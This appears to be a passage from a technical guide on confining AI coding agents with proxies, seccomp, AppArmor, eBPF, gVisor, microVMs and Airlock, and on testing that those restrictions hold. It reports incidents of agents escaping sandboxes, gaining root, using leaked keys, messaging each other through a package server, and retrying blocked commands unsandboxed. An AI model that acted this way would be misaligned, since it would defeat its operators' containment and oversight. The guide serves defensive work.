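Other services need more specific rules. Cloning a Git repository over HTTPS involves a POST request, so permitting only GET requests breaks cloning, but permitting every POST request also lets the agent push code. The proxy has to tell fetches from pushes by their paths, which end in `git-upload-pack` for a fetch and `git-receive-pack` for a push.

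| Service | What sandbox A may do | Credential | The service's own egress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | GET and HEAD | None | None |
| Code host | Fetch one repository | Short-lived, read-only, for that repository; the proxy adds it | Outside the operator's control |
| DNS | Nothing | None | Does not apply |
| Model API | Nothing, because the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox | None in the sandbox | Outside the operator's control |

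Each sandbox should have its own credentials for any service that requires them. If agents share a credential, it's impossible to tell from the logs which one did something, and revoking the credential cuts off all of them. Biometric Update reports that HashiCorp's Vault, a system for managing secrets, can issue short-lived credentials to agents that run under OpenShell.

The proxy should also remove any credentials that the agent supplies. The agents in the July incident used keys that other people had accidentally published, and a proxy that only adds the right key would have let those through. NVIDIA describes an earlier version of OpenShell that removed the sandbox's credentials from requests to the model and inserted the configured ones. The same treatment makes sense for requests to a code host, where an agent allowed to read one repository could otherwise use a stranger's key to write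 to another.

Finally, the proxy is itself a service that every agent can reach, and it has to interpret whatever they send. It should run without root and hold only the credentials for its own sandbox, and its own outbound filter on the host should limit it to the destinations its rules allow.

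## What a shared kernel leaves exposed, and when to add a virtual machine

Seccomp filters, MAC profiles and eBPF programs run inside the host's kernel, alongside the code they guard. Kernel memory holds their rules, as well as each process's user ID, capabilities and profile. If a system call that the agent is allowed to make has a flaw that lets the agent change this memory, the agent can become root on the host or drop its profile. All these controls then fail together, even if the operator wrote their rules carefully.

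Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-53362, in the kernel's IPv6 code that let a user inside a container bypass SELinux and gain root on the host. The attacker needed to be able to create network namespaces, which RHEL 10 lets ordinary users do by default. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks the system calls that create them, so an agent in a standard Docker container should not have met this condition. For hosts without the new kernel, Red Hat's workaround disables user namespaces. This breaks rootless Podman containers and some application sandboxes, and would probably break Codex's bubblewrap sandbox too.

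Each feature that an operator blocks puts some kernel code, along with any undiscovered flaws in it, out of the agent's reach. But much kernel code stays reachable, because builds need files, memory and ordinary sockets. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) count 361 system calls that Docker's filter allows unconditionally. They also warn that even a small amount of reachable code can contain many flaws.

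### Would a filter have blocked Copy Fail?

Docker decided to block AF_ALG sockets because of Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw that let an unprivileged program change the kernel's cached copies of files. Containers share that cache with the host, so Docker (2026) warns that the changes could affect the host and other containers. An attacker needed only an AF_ALG socket, which Docker's default settings still permitted when the flaw became public. An operator who had already blocked such sockets as unnecessary would have had some protection before then.

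The amount of protection depends on the mechanism. In version 29.4.2, Docker's seccomp filter began refusing AF_ALG in the `socket` call. It also blocked the older `socketcall` entirely, because seccomp can't read the socket family there. That broke networking for many 32-bit programs, so the `socketcall` block described earlier lasted only one release. Version 29.4.3 allows the call again and refuses AF_ALG through AppArmor and SELinux instead. The kernel checks their rules when it creates the socket, whichever call the program used.

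| Protection | AF_ALG through `socket` | AF_ALG through `socketcall` |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's defaults before 29.4.2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Docker 29.4.2 | Refused | Refused, with every other use of the call |
| Docker 29.4.3 on a host without AppArmor or SELinux | Refused | Allowed |
| Docker 29.4.3 with AppArmor, or with SELinux and Docker's new policy module | Refused | Refused |
| Landlock, or the eBPF address filters, alone | Allowed | Allowed |

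The `agent-python` profile replaces Docker's AppArmor profile, so it lacks Docker's new rule against AF_ALG sockets. It still blocks them because its only network rule permits TCP over IPv4. Docker lists Debian among the systems where the AppArmor rule works, but Debian's manual lists network rules as unsupported, so operators on Debian should test the rule.

According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), kernel developers merged a fix on 1 April, the person who had reported the flaw published a working exploit on 29 April, and Red Hat released its first fixed kernel on 4 May. Docker wrote on 27 May that Ubuntu still had no fixed kernel. During those weeks, blocking the socket was the best protection many operators had, but Docker still calls the kernel update the real fix.

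### How far agents have got

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* showed on a benchmark that frontier models could often escape containers with common misconfigurations. Those results predate stronger models, including the ones in OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI reported that two agents in that incident independently gained root on the virtual machine around their sandbox.

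Root on that virtual machine gives an agent control over every container, profile and filter inside it, but does not by itself give control of the physical host. Anything that must survive such a break-in therefore has to run outside the virtual machine.

### gVisor, microVMs and full virtual machines

A second boundary gives the agent a different kernel from the host's. There are three common ways to do this.

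gVisor is a program on the host that acts as a kernel. It receives the agent's system calls and carries them out itself, and it asks the host's kernel only for the things it can't do alone. A flaw in the host's version of a call is out of reach if gVisor never makes that call.

A microVM runs a real Linux kernel on virtual hardware, and the processor keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's. A virtual machine monitor, such as Firecracker, runs on the host and supplies a few simple devices. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that an agent would have to escape the monitor to reach the host. Amazon uses Firecracker for its Lambda and Fargate services. Kata Containers puts each container in its own lightweight virtual machine, so operators can keep their existing images.

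A full virtual machine works the same way but offers more virtual hardware and can run other operating systems.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the agent's calls | The host's | gVisor | A guest Linux kernel | A guest kernel of any kind |
| What the agent still shares with the host | The whole kernel | The parts of the kernel that gVisor uses | The processor, the monitor and the kernel's virtualisation code | The same, usually with more virtual devices |
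| Startup | Under a second | Similar to a container | Low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker | Several seconds to a minute |
| Compatibility | Almost all Linux software | Trouble with some build tools | Almost all Linux software; graphics processors are awkward | The widest, including kernel modules |

The Firecracker startup time comes from *Tracekit Box* (2026). The other startup times are rough general figures rather than results from one test. Wang and Zheng warn that gVisor slows or breaks build tools that depend on the finer details of system calls.

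Boot time is often a small part of the wait for a sandbox. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, found that a container with pandas, PyTorch and NLTK took 17.4 seconds to become ready on a machine that had none of the image stored. Downloading and unpacking the layer with those packages took 15.0 of those seconds. Keeping images on the host saves far more time than a microVM's boot adds.

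### What one comparison measured

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five sandbox products on the same server. They counted the different system calls each product made to the host's kernel while Python loaded pandas, and ran 28 checks for host details that a program inside the sandbox could read.

| Product | Kernel version inside | Different calls to the host | Checks that revealed host details |
|---|---|---|---|
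| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Its own, 6.12.8 | 8 | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | Its own, 6.1.158 | 13 | 0 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | Its own, 6.12.68 | 25 | 0 |
| gVisor | An imitation of 4.19 | 41 | 2 |
| Daytona (ordinary container) | The host's, 6.8.0 | 62 | 10 |

The first three are microVMs. The counts cover the calls each product used. Each product's own seccomp filter sets the upper limit, which is 55 calls for Firecracker and 84 for gVisor.

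Daytona runs containers in privileged mode, which turns off the seccomp filter and AppArmor profile that a standard Docker container has. An operator can't restore them without changing Daytona's source code. Anyone who buys a sandbox product should check whether it uses privileged mode before writing a profile.

A microVM can also have weak settings. Arrakis let ordinary programs in the guest use the kernel's virtualisation device, which exposes more code to attack. The self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same Firecracker release for 399 days. Adding a virtual machine means somebody has to update the monitor and the guest kernel as well as the host kernel.

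For an agent that runs downloaded code as root on a server with anything valuable on it, a microVM seems the best default. gVisor is a reasonable substitute on cloud machines that don't support nested virtualisation, provided the project's build tools work under it. A full virtual machine makes sense if the task needs kernel modules, eBPF or a GPU. A container with a strict profile may be enough for short tasks that a developer supervises, but Copy Fail shows that it can suddenly stop being enough.

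### Moving the Python project into a microVM

If the operator runs the Python agent in a microVM, the agent could use Copy Fail to change cached files only in the guest, where it is already root, unless the host shares file memory with the guest. However, not all of the earlier restrictions carry over to the microVM.

When an agent in a virtual machine opens `/etc/pip.conf`, the guest's kernel handles the call, so an AppArmor profile on the host can't refuse it. The operator has to load the profile in the guest and keep the agent in a container there. An agent running as full root in the guest can unload the profile, which may be acceptable when only the host needs protection.

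For the same reason, the host's cgroup hooks no longer run when the agent calls `connect`. But the agent's packets still leave through a virtual interface on the host, so an eBPF program attached to that interface can enforce the rule about 10.20.0.5 without relying on the guest.

The Landlock features available in a virtual machine depend on the guest's kernel. Linux 6.1, which E2B uses, supports rules for files but not for ports, and Sandlock won't start on it. But an operator who controls the guest image can install a newer kernel there without changing the host.

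Many microVMs also have a direct channel to the host, which programs use through AF_VSOCK sockets. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker's version to give the guest only the channels the host chooses. The host service should treat everything it receives as hostile.

### Confining the virtual machine's own process

The monitor is an ordinary process on the host. If an agent breaks out of the guest by taking over the monitor, it can do whatever the host lets that process do. A MAC profile on the monitor can prevent the agent from reading another sandbox's disk or connecting to an internal database, but the profile can't help if the agent exploits the host's kernel directly.

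Meta confines its virtual machine monitor, crosvm, with BpfJailer, the BPF LSM system described earlier. Wisehart calls this a key part of the microVM system that Meta built for untrusted code.

According to Wisehart, the program that manages the virtual machine starts a BpfJailer client, which enters the jail and then replaces itself with crosvm. The rules therefore apply to crosvm and its child processes before the guest boots. If BpfJailer is down, no new virtual machine can start. This is the right way to fail for untrusted code, though Wisehart lists it as a drawback.

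Other operators have to set this up themselves. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that none of the five products had an AppArmor profile on its engine process. Operators of the three microVM products can add one by starting the monitor from a systemd service that names the profile. They suggest `docker-default`, but that profile leaves ordinary files unrestricted. A custom profile that permits only the guest's disk image, the virtualisation device, the network interface and the control socket would restrict the monitor much more. gVisor ignores the AppArmor setting in a container's configuration, so attaching a profile to gVisor requires changing its source code.

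Host rules can also protect a guest from other programs on the host. Lilly and Wisehart describe this for WhatsApp, where user data is held in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host. Meta's eBPF programs stop other processes from attaching a debugger to the virtual machine's QEMU process or sending it signals.

### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

OpenAI announced in its August incident report that high-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers control the network, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. OpenAI says it designed the system assuming that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised.

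The July sandboxes already had a virtual machine around them, so the second network layer may be the more important change. OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. These changes address the route the agents took through the package server.

An operator with one server can use the same arrangement. The first layer is the eBPF program at the host's end of the interface, and the second can be a cloud provider's firewall or a separate gateway that lets the sandbox host reach only the package mirror. An agent with root on the host could remove the eBPF program, but the second layer would still restrict its traffic. The two layers need different administrator credentials, or one stolen key could give access to both.

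OpenAI has described this design, but its report gives no test results, and some of the work was unfinished in August. The DNS bypass happened a few weeks later, in September, and it is unclear whether that training run had the new controls.

### Airlock: enforcement in a separate protected machine

A supervisor on the host is out of the agent's reach only while the host is uncompromised. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for compromised hosts. They put the agent in one confidential virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another, called the Airlock VM. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a set of processor and firmware features, protects the two machines from each other and from the host.

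The agent's machine has only two routes to the outside, a socket device and a file system, and the Airlock VM runs both. The firmware lets the agent's machine share one area of memory with the Airlock VM but none with the host. The supervisor handles connection requests as it does in ordinary OpenShell, and the Airlock VM logs them. The Airlock VM also checks file requests, so the file policy covers every process in the agent's machine and holds even if the agent controls the kernel there.

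Abdollahi and colleagues assume an attacker who does control that kernel. The host's operating system and virtual machine monitor may be malicious and work with the agent. They trust the hardware, the firmware and all the software in the Airlock VM, and they trust the user to write a correct policy. Under these assumptions, Airlock provides four guarantees.

| Guarantee | Limit |
|---|---|
| The policy still applies after the agent takes over its own machine | A flaw in the Airlock VM or the firmware would undo this |
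| The agent can't read the real credentials | A permitted website could reveal one in its reply |
| The host can't read or alter the traffic between the two machines | It can delay the traffic or stop the machines |
| Earlier log entries survive a later takeover of the Airlock VM | The last few seconds of file accesses, plain HTTP requests and DNS lookups may be missing |

To provide the last guarantee, Airlock copies its log to a service outside the machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new HTTPS connection waits until its log entry is stored there.

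Two virtual machines that share memory have to notify each other whenever one leaves a request there. The signal usually goes through the host. Airlock's firmware delivers it directly, which cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds. Both times are for connections between separate virtual machines, so they don't show that Airlock is faster than ordinary OpenShell.

Socket throughput was 51–70% lower than between two programs in the same virtual machine, but it still ranged from 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second, more than most internet connections carry. Most file operations lost at most 14% of their performance, but the median delay was 2.5 times as long for small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued.

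The effect on whole tasks was small because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Across 12 tasks, with six runs of each, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. The external log raised it to 95.0 seconds. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agents' answers were correct.

All these times are approximate because the team measured them on a small development board that imitates Arm's features in software. No commercial processor with those features was available. The team tested Airlock's speed but not its resistance to attack, and used an analysis of the design to argue that it is secure.

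Airlock doesn't cover physical attacks, hardware or firmware faults, denial of service, or errors in the agent's work. It reduces hidden channels between the agent and the host but doesn't remove them all. Protecting stored data from tampering requires further measures.

The most important exclusion here is the misuse of permitted services. If Airlock's policy allowed the requests that OpenAI's agents used to exploit the package server, Airlock would log those requests and pass them on.

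Until the hardware is available, an operator can get part of the benefit by running the proxy in a second ordinary virtual machine or on another physical machine. An agent that takes over its own guest then can't change the proxy's rules. If both virtual machines run on one host, the operator still has to trust that host. A separate physical machine removes that need, as long as the sandbox host's only route out is through the proxy.

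## Testing that the restrictions hold

A missing profile or filter has no visible effect until the agent does something the rule should have stopped. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations because a third party's test environment had internet access by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on one layer, the environment's configuration, and now wants its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

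The operator of the Python sandbox can do this in stages, starting with what the kernel has attached to each process.

### Checking every process from the host

The earlier check of the AppArmor profile should cover every process in the container's cgroup. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Access to Resources with AppArmor* suggests reading the first process's profile from inside the container, but this misses the other processes and relies on a program in the sandbox to report the profile.

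Before the check, the operator should start a command through the agent's usual shell tool that starts a child of its own, start another with `docker exec`, and leave them all running. In this script, `$pid` is the host's number for the container's first process, which `docker inspect` prints:

```sh
cg=/sys/fs/cgroup$(cut -d: -f3 /proc/$pid/cgroup)
for p in $(find "$cg" -name cgroup.procs -exec cat {} +); do
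  echo "$p $(cat /proc/$p/attr/current)"
  grep -E '^(CapEff|Seccomp)' /proc/$p/status
done
bpftool cgroup show "$cg" effective
bpftool net show
```

Each process should have the profile `agent-python (enforce)` and the capability value `00000000a80425fb`, which represents Docker's 14 default capabilities. That value doesn't show which capabilities AppArmor denies, so a test has to check those denials.

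`Seccomp: 2` means that a filter is active. The kernel makes this visible from outside the process because a process that queries its own filter may be killed for doing so, or get an answer that makes seccomp look disabled (Cook, */proc/pid/status*). A later change made the number of filters visible too (Cook, 2020, *seccomp*). If a launcher adds one filter to Docker's own, each of the agent's commands should have two. A command with only one probably started through `docker exec` without the launcher.

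The last two lines of the script list the eBPF programs that apply to the cgroup, including those it inherits from `sandboxes.slice`, and the programs on the host's network interfaces. This output doesn't show whether the address table is right.

### One refusal and one success for each rule

The operator runs these tests as root in the container. Each forbidden operation they attempt is harmless even if it succeeds. The image needs a dummy file at `/root/test-secret`, and the operator needs a test server at 10.20.0.6 that accepts connections on port 443.

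| Rule | Must fail | Must succeed | Log entry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writing to `/etc` | Open `/etc/pip.conf` for appending and write nothing: "Permission denied" | Create and delete a file in `/workspace` | AppArmor denial with the path |
| No permission changes in `/etc` | `chmod 0444 /etc/pip.conf`, which is already its mode: "Permission denied" | `chmod` on a new file in `/workspace` | AppArmor denial with the path |
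| No reading in `/root` | Read `/root/test-secret`: "Permission denied" | Read `/etc/pip.conf` | AppArmor denial with the path |
| No new user namespaces | `unshare --user true`: "Operation not permitted" | Start an ordinary child process | Seccomp entry, if the filter requests logging |
| No io_uring | Call `io_uring_setup` with a null pointer: error 1 | Read a file in the ordinary way | Seccomp entry, if the filter requests logging |
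| Only the mirror's address | Connect to 10.20.0.6 on port 443: "Operation not permitted", at once | Download a package from 10.20.0.5 | Record from the eBPF program |
| Only port 443 | Connect to 10.20.0.5 on port 8443: "Operation not permitted", at once | The same download | Record from the eBPF program |
| No UDP | Open a UDP socket: "Permission denied" | Open a TCP socket | AppArmor denial with the socket type |
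| No DNS | Look up a new name under a domain the operator owns: no answer | Look up the mirror's name, which is in `/etc/hosts` | AppArmor denial; no query at the domain's own name server |

The tests need to include operations that must succeed, because otherwise a broken test could look like a working rule. Even with no restriction in place, reading a secret fails if the file doesn't exist, and a connection fails if the server is down. The operator should therefore first check that an unrestricted container can connect to the test server.

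The error number helps to identify why a call failed. In the io_uring test, an unfiltered call would fail with error 14 because the kernel would try to use the null pointer. Error 1 means that something refused the call earlier. This is normally the seccomp filter, but a host setting that disables io_uring gives the same error.

One layer can also block an operation before another layer has a chance to check it. AppArmor refuses the UDP socket before the eBPF datagram hook runs, so the UDP test doesn't test that hook. To test it, the operator can start a disposable container under `sandboxes.slice` without the AppArmor profile, give it sandbox A's address rules, and send a datagram to the test server. To test the filter at the host end of the interface, the operator should start the disposable container outside `sandboxes.slice` so that the connection hook doesn't run. The forbidden connection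 should then time out instead of failing at once. If the container's root filesystem is read-only, the tests in `/etc` need a writable copy, because otherwise the read-only filesystem could cause the refusal.

Test commands should run the same way as the agent's commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, commands that a person types at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands. The model may then retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the user has to decline. A script that sends fixed commands through the agent's shell tool avoids these retries, and its results don't depend on the model's behavior. The script should also record the results itself, because an agent could rewrite them. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, which lists what it can reach from inside a sandbox, does not yet address this problem.

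### Matching refusals to log entries

Each test run should include its own number in the file names it uses and the domain names it looks up, so that the operator can match every refusal to an entry on the log server. A test fails if its entry is missing, even if the kernel refused the operation.

On a default installation, several log entries will be missing. The kernel logs seccomp's ordinary refusals only if the filter was loaded with `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_LOG`, which Docker's default profile doesn't set. According to the Linux man-pages, the flag has existed since Linux 4.14, and even when it is set, an administrator can mute particular kinds of refusal through `/proc/sys/kernel/seccomp/actions_logged`. The short eBPF program in the network section also refuses connections without logging them, and the address tests can't pass until it does.

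### GitLab's sandbox and the rule to refuse to start

GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs agents as automated jobs on machines called runners, and confines them with Anthropic's sandbox runtime. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the runtime is missing or can't create the user and mount namespaces it needs, the job by default prints a warning and runs without the sandbox. The network policy then has no effect, and the agent can reach everything the runner can reach.

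Even a careful operator could cause this by accident, by keeping Docker's default seccomp filter on the runner. Upgrading to Ubuntu 24.04 or later can also cause it, because the default AppArmor policy there stops bubblewrap from creating user namespaces. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if its sandbox can't start.

To keep agents working when the sandbox is unavailable, GitLab by default runs them without it and logs a warning. But people rarely read the log of a job that succeeded, so the warning could go unnoticed for months, whereas somebody would soon repair a failed job. An administrator can make the job stop with an error instead by ticking "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". The equivalent setting in Claude Code is `failIfUnavailable`.

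GitLab's setting checks for a command named `srt` inside the job, but a project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab says it cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. It also notes in its security guidance that the setup script runs outside the sandbox, where it has access tokens belonging to the person who started the job.

An agent sandbox should refuse to start if any protection it relies on is missing, and the check should run on the host so that neither the image nor the agent can supply the result. Kubernetes does this for AppArmor by rejecting a pod whose profile isn't loaded. Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent likewise gets no tools if the service that looks up its permissions keeps failing. For jobs that may run unprotected, GitLab recommends a firewall on the runner's host or a Kubernetes network policy, and either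 is worth having even with the strict setting.

### What to test again after a change

| Change | What can go wrong | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Landlock rules, AppArmor's network rules or namespace settings work differently | Everything, after the reboot |
| Container runtime | New default filters, or a fault like the runc flaw that dropped the profile | The attachment check, all refusals, and ordinary tasks |
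| Image | Different paths, a different user ID or a missing sandbox program | The attachment check, the file tests, and ordinary tasks |
| Allowlist | A rule that is too broad, or a new service that gives the agent another way out | The network tests from every sandbox, and tests of the new service |

Changes to the image can break the sandbox. GitLab once kept its sandbox settings in a directory under `/opt`, and the setup command failed on images that don't run as root because only root can create directories there. GitLab fixed this by moving the directory to `/var/tmp`, where any user can create one.

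After an allowlist change, the operator should test what the new service refuses as well as whether the sandbox can connect to it. An approved service can become a way out of the sandbox, a risk that InfoQ (2026) also notes, so it should refuse any uploads, administrative commands and requests for outside addresses that the task doesn't need. The operator also has to run the network tests from the other sandboxes to catch a wrong prefix length in the shared table.

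### Measuring the work that the rules break

Strict rules cause failures that don't look like refusals. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists symptoms such as "address already in use" and "Cannot connect to Docker daemon", with the sandbox rule that causes each one. A team that doesn't recognise these symptoms may spend a day looking for a bug elsewhere, or switch the sandbox off.

To measure how much the restrictions interfere with ordinary work, the operator can run a fixed set of harmless, ordinary tasks with and without them, using a disposable machine for the unrestricted runs. Suppose 4 of 40 tasks succeed only without the restrictions, and 1 succeeds only with them. Restrictions don't normally help a task, so some of the difference is probably chance, because an agent doesn't do the same thing every time. Repeating each task several times reduces this noise. Replaying the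 recorded commands from a successful run with the restrictions on removes the model's variation and shows which command the rules break, but it can't show whether the agent would have found another way.

Success rates also don't show when agents rely on awkward workarounds. GitLab's rules used to block most of `/tmp`, so agents copied repositories into the project's own directory. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* opened `/tmp` and moved the sandbox's settings file to a directory that agents can't write to. A more serious failure came in June, when a change to the default configuration stopped some agents from starting in the sandbox. According to GitLab's incident report, *2026-06-03* (2026), jobs could not start in projects with the default setup but still started in those with custom setups. Running a few ordinary tasks on the default configuration would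 have caught the failure.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Repeating the `/etc/pip.conf` test 300 times on one running container adds almost no information, because the kernel applies the same rule each time. Repetition is useful for results that depend partly on chance, such as whether the network filter is ready before the agent's first command. To test this, each trial should start a new sandbox and immediately try a forbidden connection.

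Suppose each start fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n starts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of 300 trials fails, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If one of the 300 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Even with no failures in 300 trials, the rate could be just under 1%, which would leave almost 10 sandboxes unprotected each day in a service that starts 1,000 a day.

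The same arithmetic applies to published results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a sandbox that intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in its developers' own evaluation. If such a figure came from 20 independent attempts, it would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Detecting rare events takes far more trials. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents in six, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had an almost 99% chance of missing all six. The runs also weren't independent, since four of the six affected the same organisation.

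### Why an agent that adapts breaks the calculation

The bound assumes that future attempts resemble the trials and succeed with the same probability. An agent breaks that assumption if it uses the error from one attempt to choose the next.

Suppose a mistake in the address table leaves one forbidden address open among the 16.8 million in 10.0.0.0/8. Testing random addresses would almost never find it. But if the address belongs to a database named in the project's configuration file, an agent that reads the file may try it first. Once an attempt works, the agent can repeat it or share it, as OpenAI's agents could through the messages they left on the package server.

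A new model can change how likely the restrictions are to hold, even when the sandbox stays the same. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. An operator also cannot rely on the developer's tests of the model. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the July incidents.

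Adversarial testing is more informative here than extra repetitions. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, it should stop and report. An operator can record the result as "this model found no way out in 20 hours", along with the kernel and rule versions, but should not convert it to a percentage. AISI's escape benchmark helps operators choose which misconfigurations to test first.

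### Scoring sandboxes by layer

Buyers often have only a vendor's word that a product is "sandboxed". *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds, March 2026) is meant to make the term more precise. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each for strength, from 0 to 4, and granularity, from 0 to 3.

Strength measures how hard a restriction is to bypass. A proxy setting that programs can ignore scores 1, a separate program that enforces the rule scores 2, enforcement by the kernel scores 3, and a resource that doesn't exist inside the sandbox scores 4. Granularity runs from 1 for an on/off switch to 3 for rules that depend on the content of each request. A score of 3.2 means strength 3 and granularity 2, and a dash means the product doesn't address the layer.

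| Layer | E2B | Claude Code on a user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4.2 | – |
| Files | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Network | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Credentials | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Control over actions, such as deletions | – | 2.3 |
| Logging | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The scores are most useful for finding gaps. E2B's microVMs get the top score for isolation but only 1 for credentials, which means the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. georgebuilds says the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials, and calls it a "false sense of security".

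The scores don't show whether a given installation works. SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the scoring guide, warns that a score based on documentation and source code is preliminary and no substitute for a security audit. It also scores what a product can do when configured, even if the feature is off by default, as Claude Code's sandbox is. The guide limits a layer to strength 1 if the product has an escape hatch, and Anthropic uses that term for Claude Code's unsandboxed retry. The 3s in the table therefore seem to describe Claude Code in its strictest configuration.

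Scorers may also disagree about the running example. The guide reserves strength 3 for kernel rules that even the operator can't weaken during a session, yet it gives a 3 to eBPF network filters, which an operator can change at any time. An administrator can also reload the AppArmor profile, so scorers could give the profile a 2 or a 3.

The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the higher score at each layer, which assumes that the products work together. Anthropic's runtime inside a container that blocks user namespaces would get the better of the two scores at each layer, even if the runtime failed to start.

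The project's test tool, `ast-probe`, runs inside a sandbox and can detect changes between releases. According to its documentation, it can't see logs kept outside the sandbox, or recognise AppArmor and SELinux rules that let a program open a file but not write to it. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece, says that the taxonomy is still awaiting community review and that most of its scores for 26 products come from documentation. The piece is by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments. He tried to score OpenAI's July sandbox from public reports but found too little information for several layers.

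He also notes that the logging score doesn't measure how long a warning takes to reach a person, and that no layer covers what happens after an escape. An auditor can test both by running one forbidden operation without telling the staff on call, then timing how long they take to notice it, stop the sandbox and revoke its credentials.
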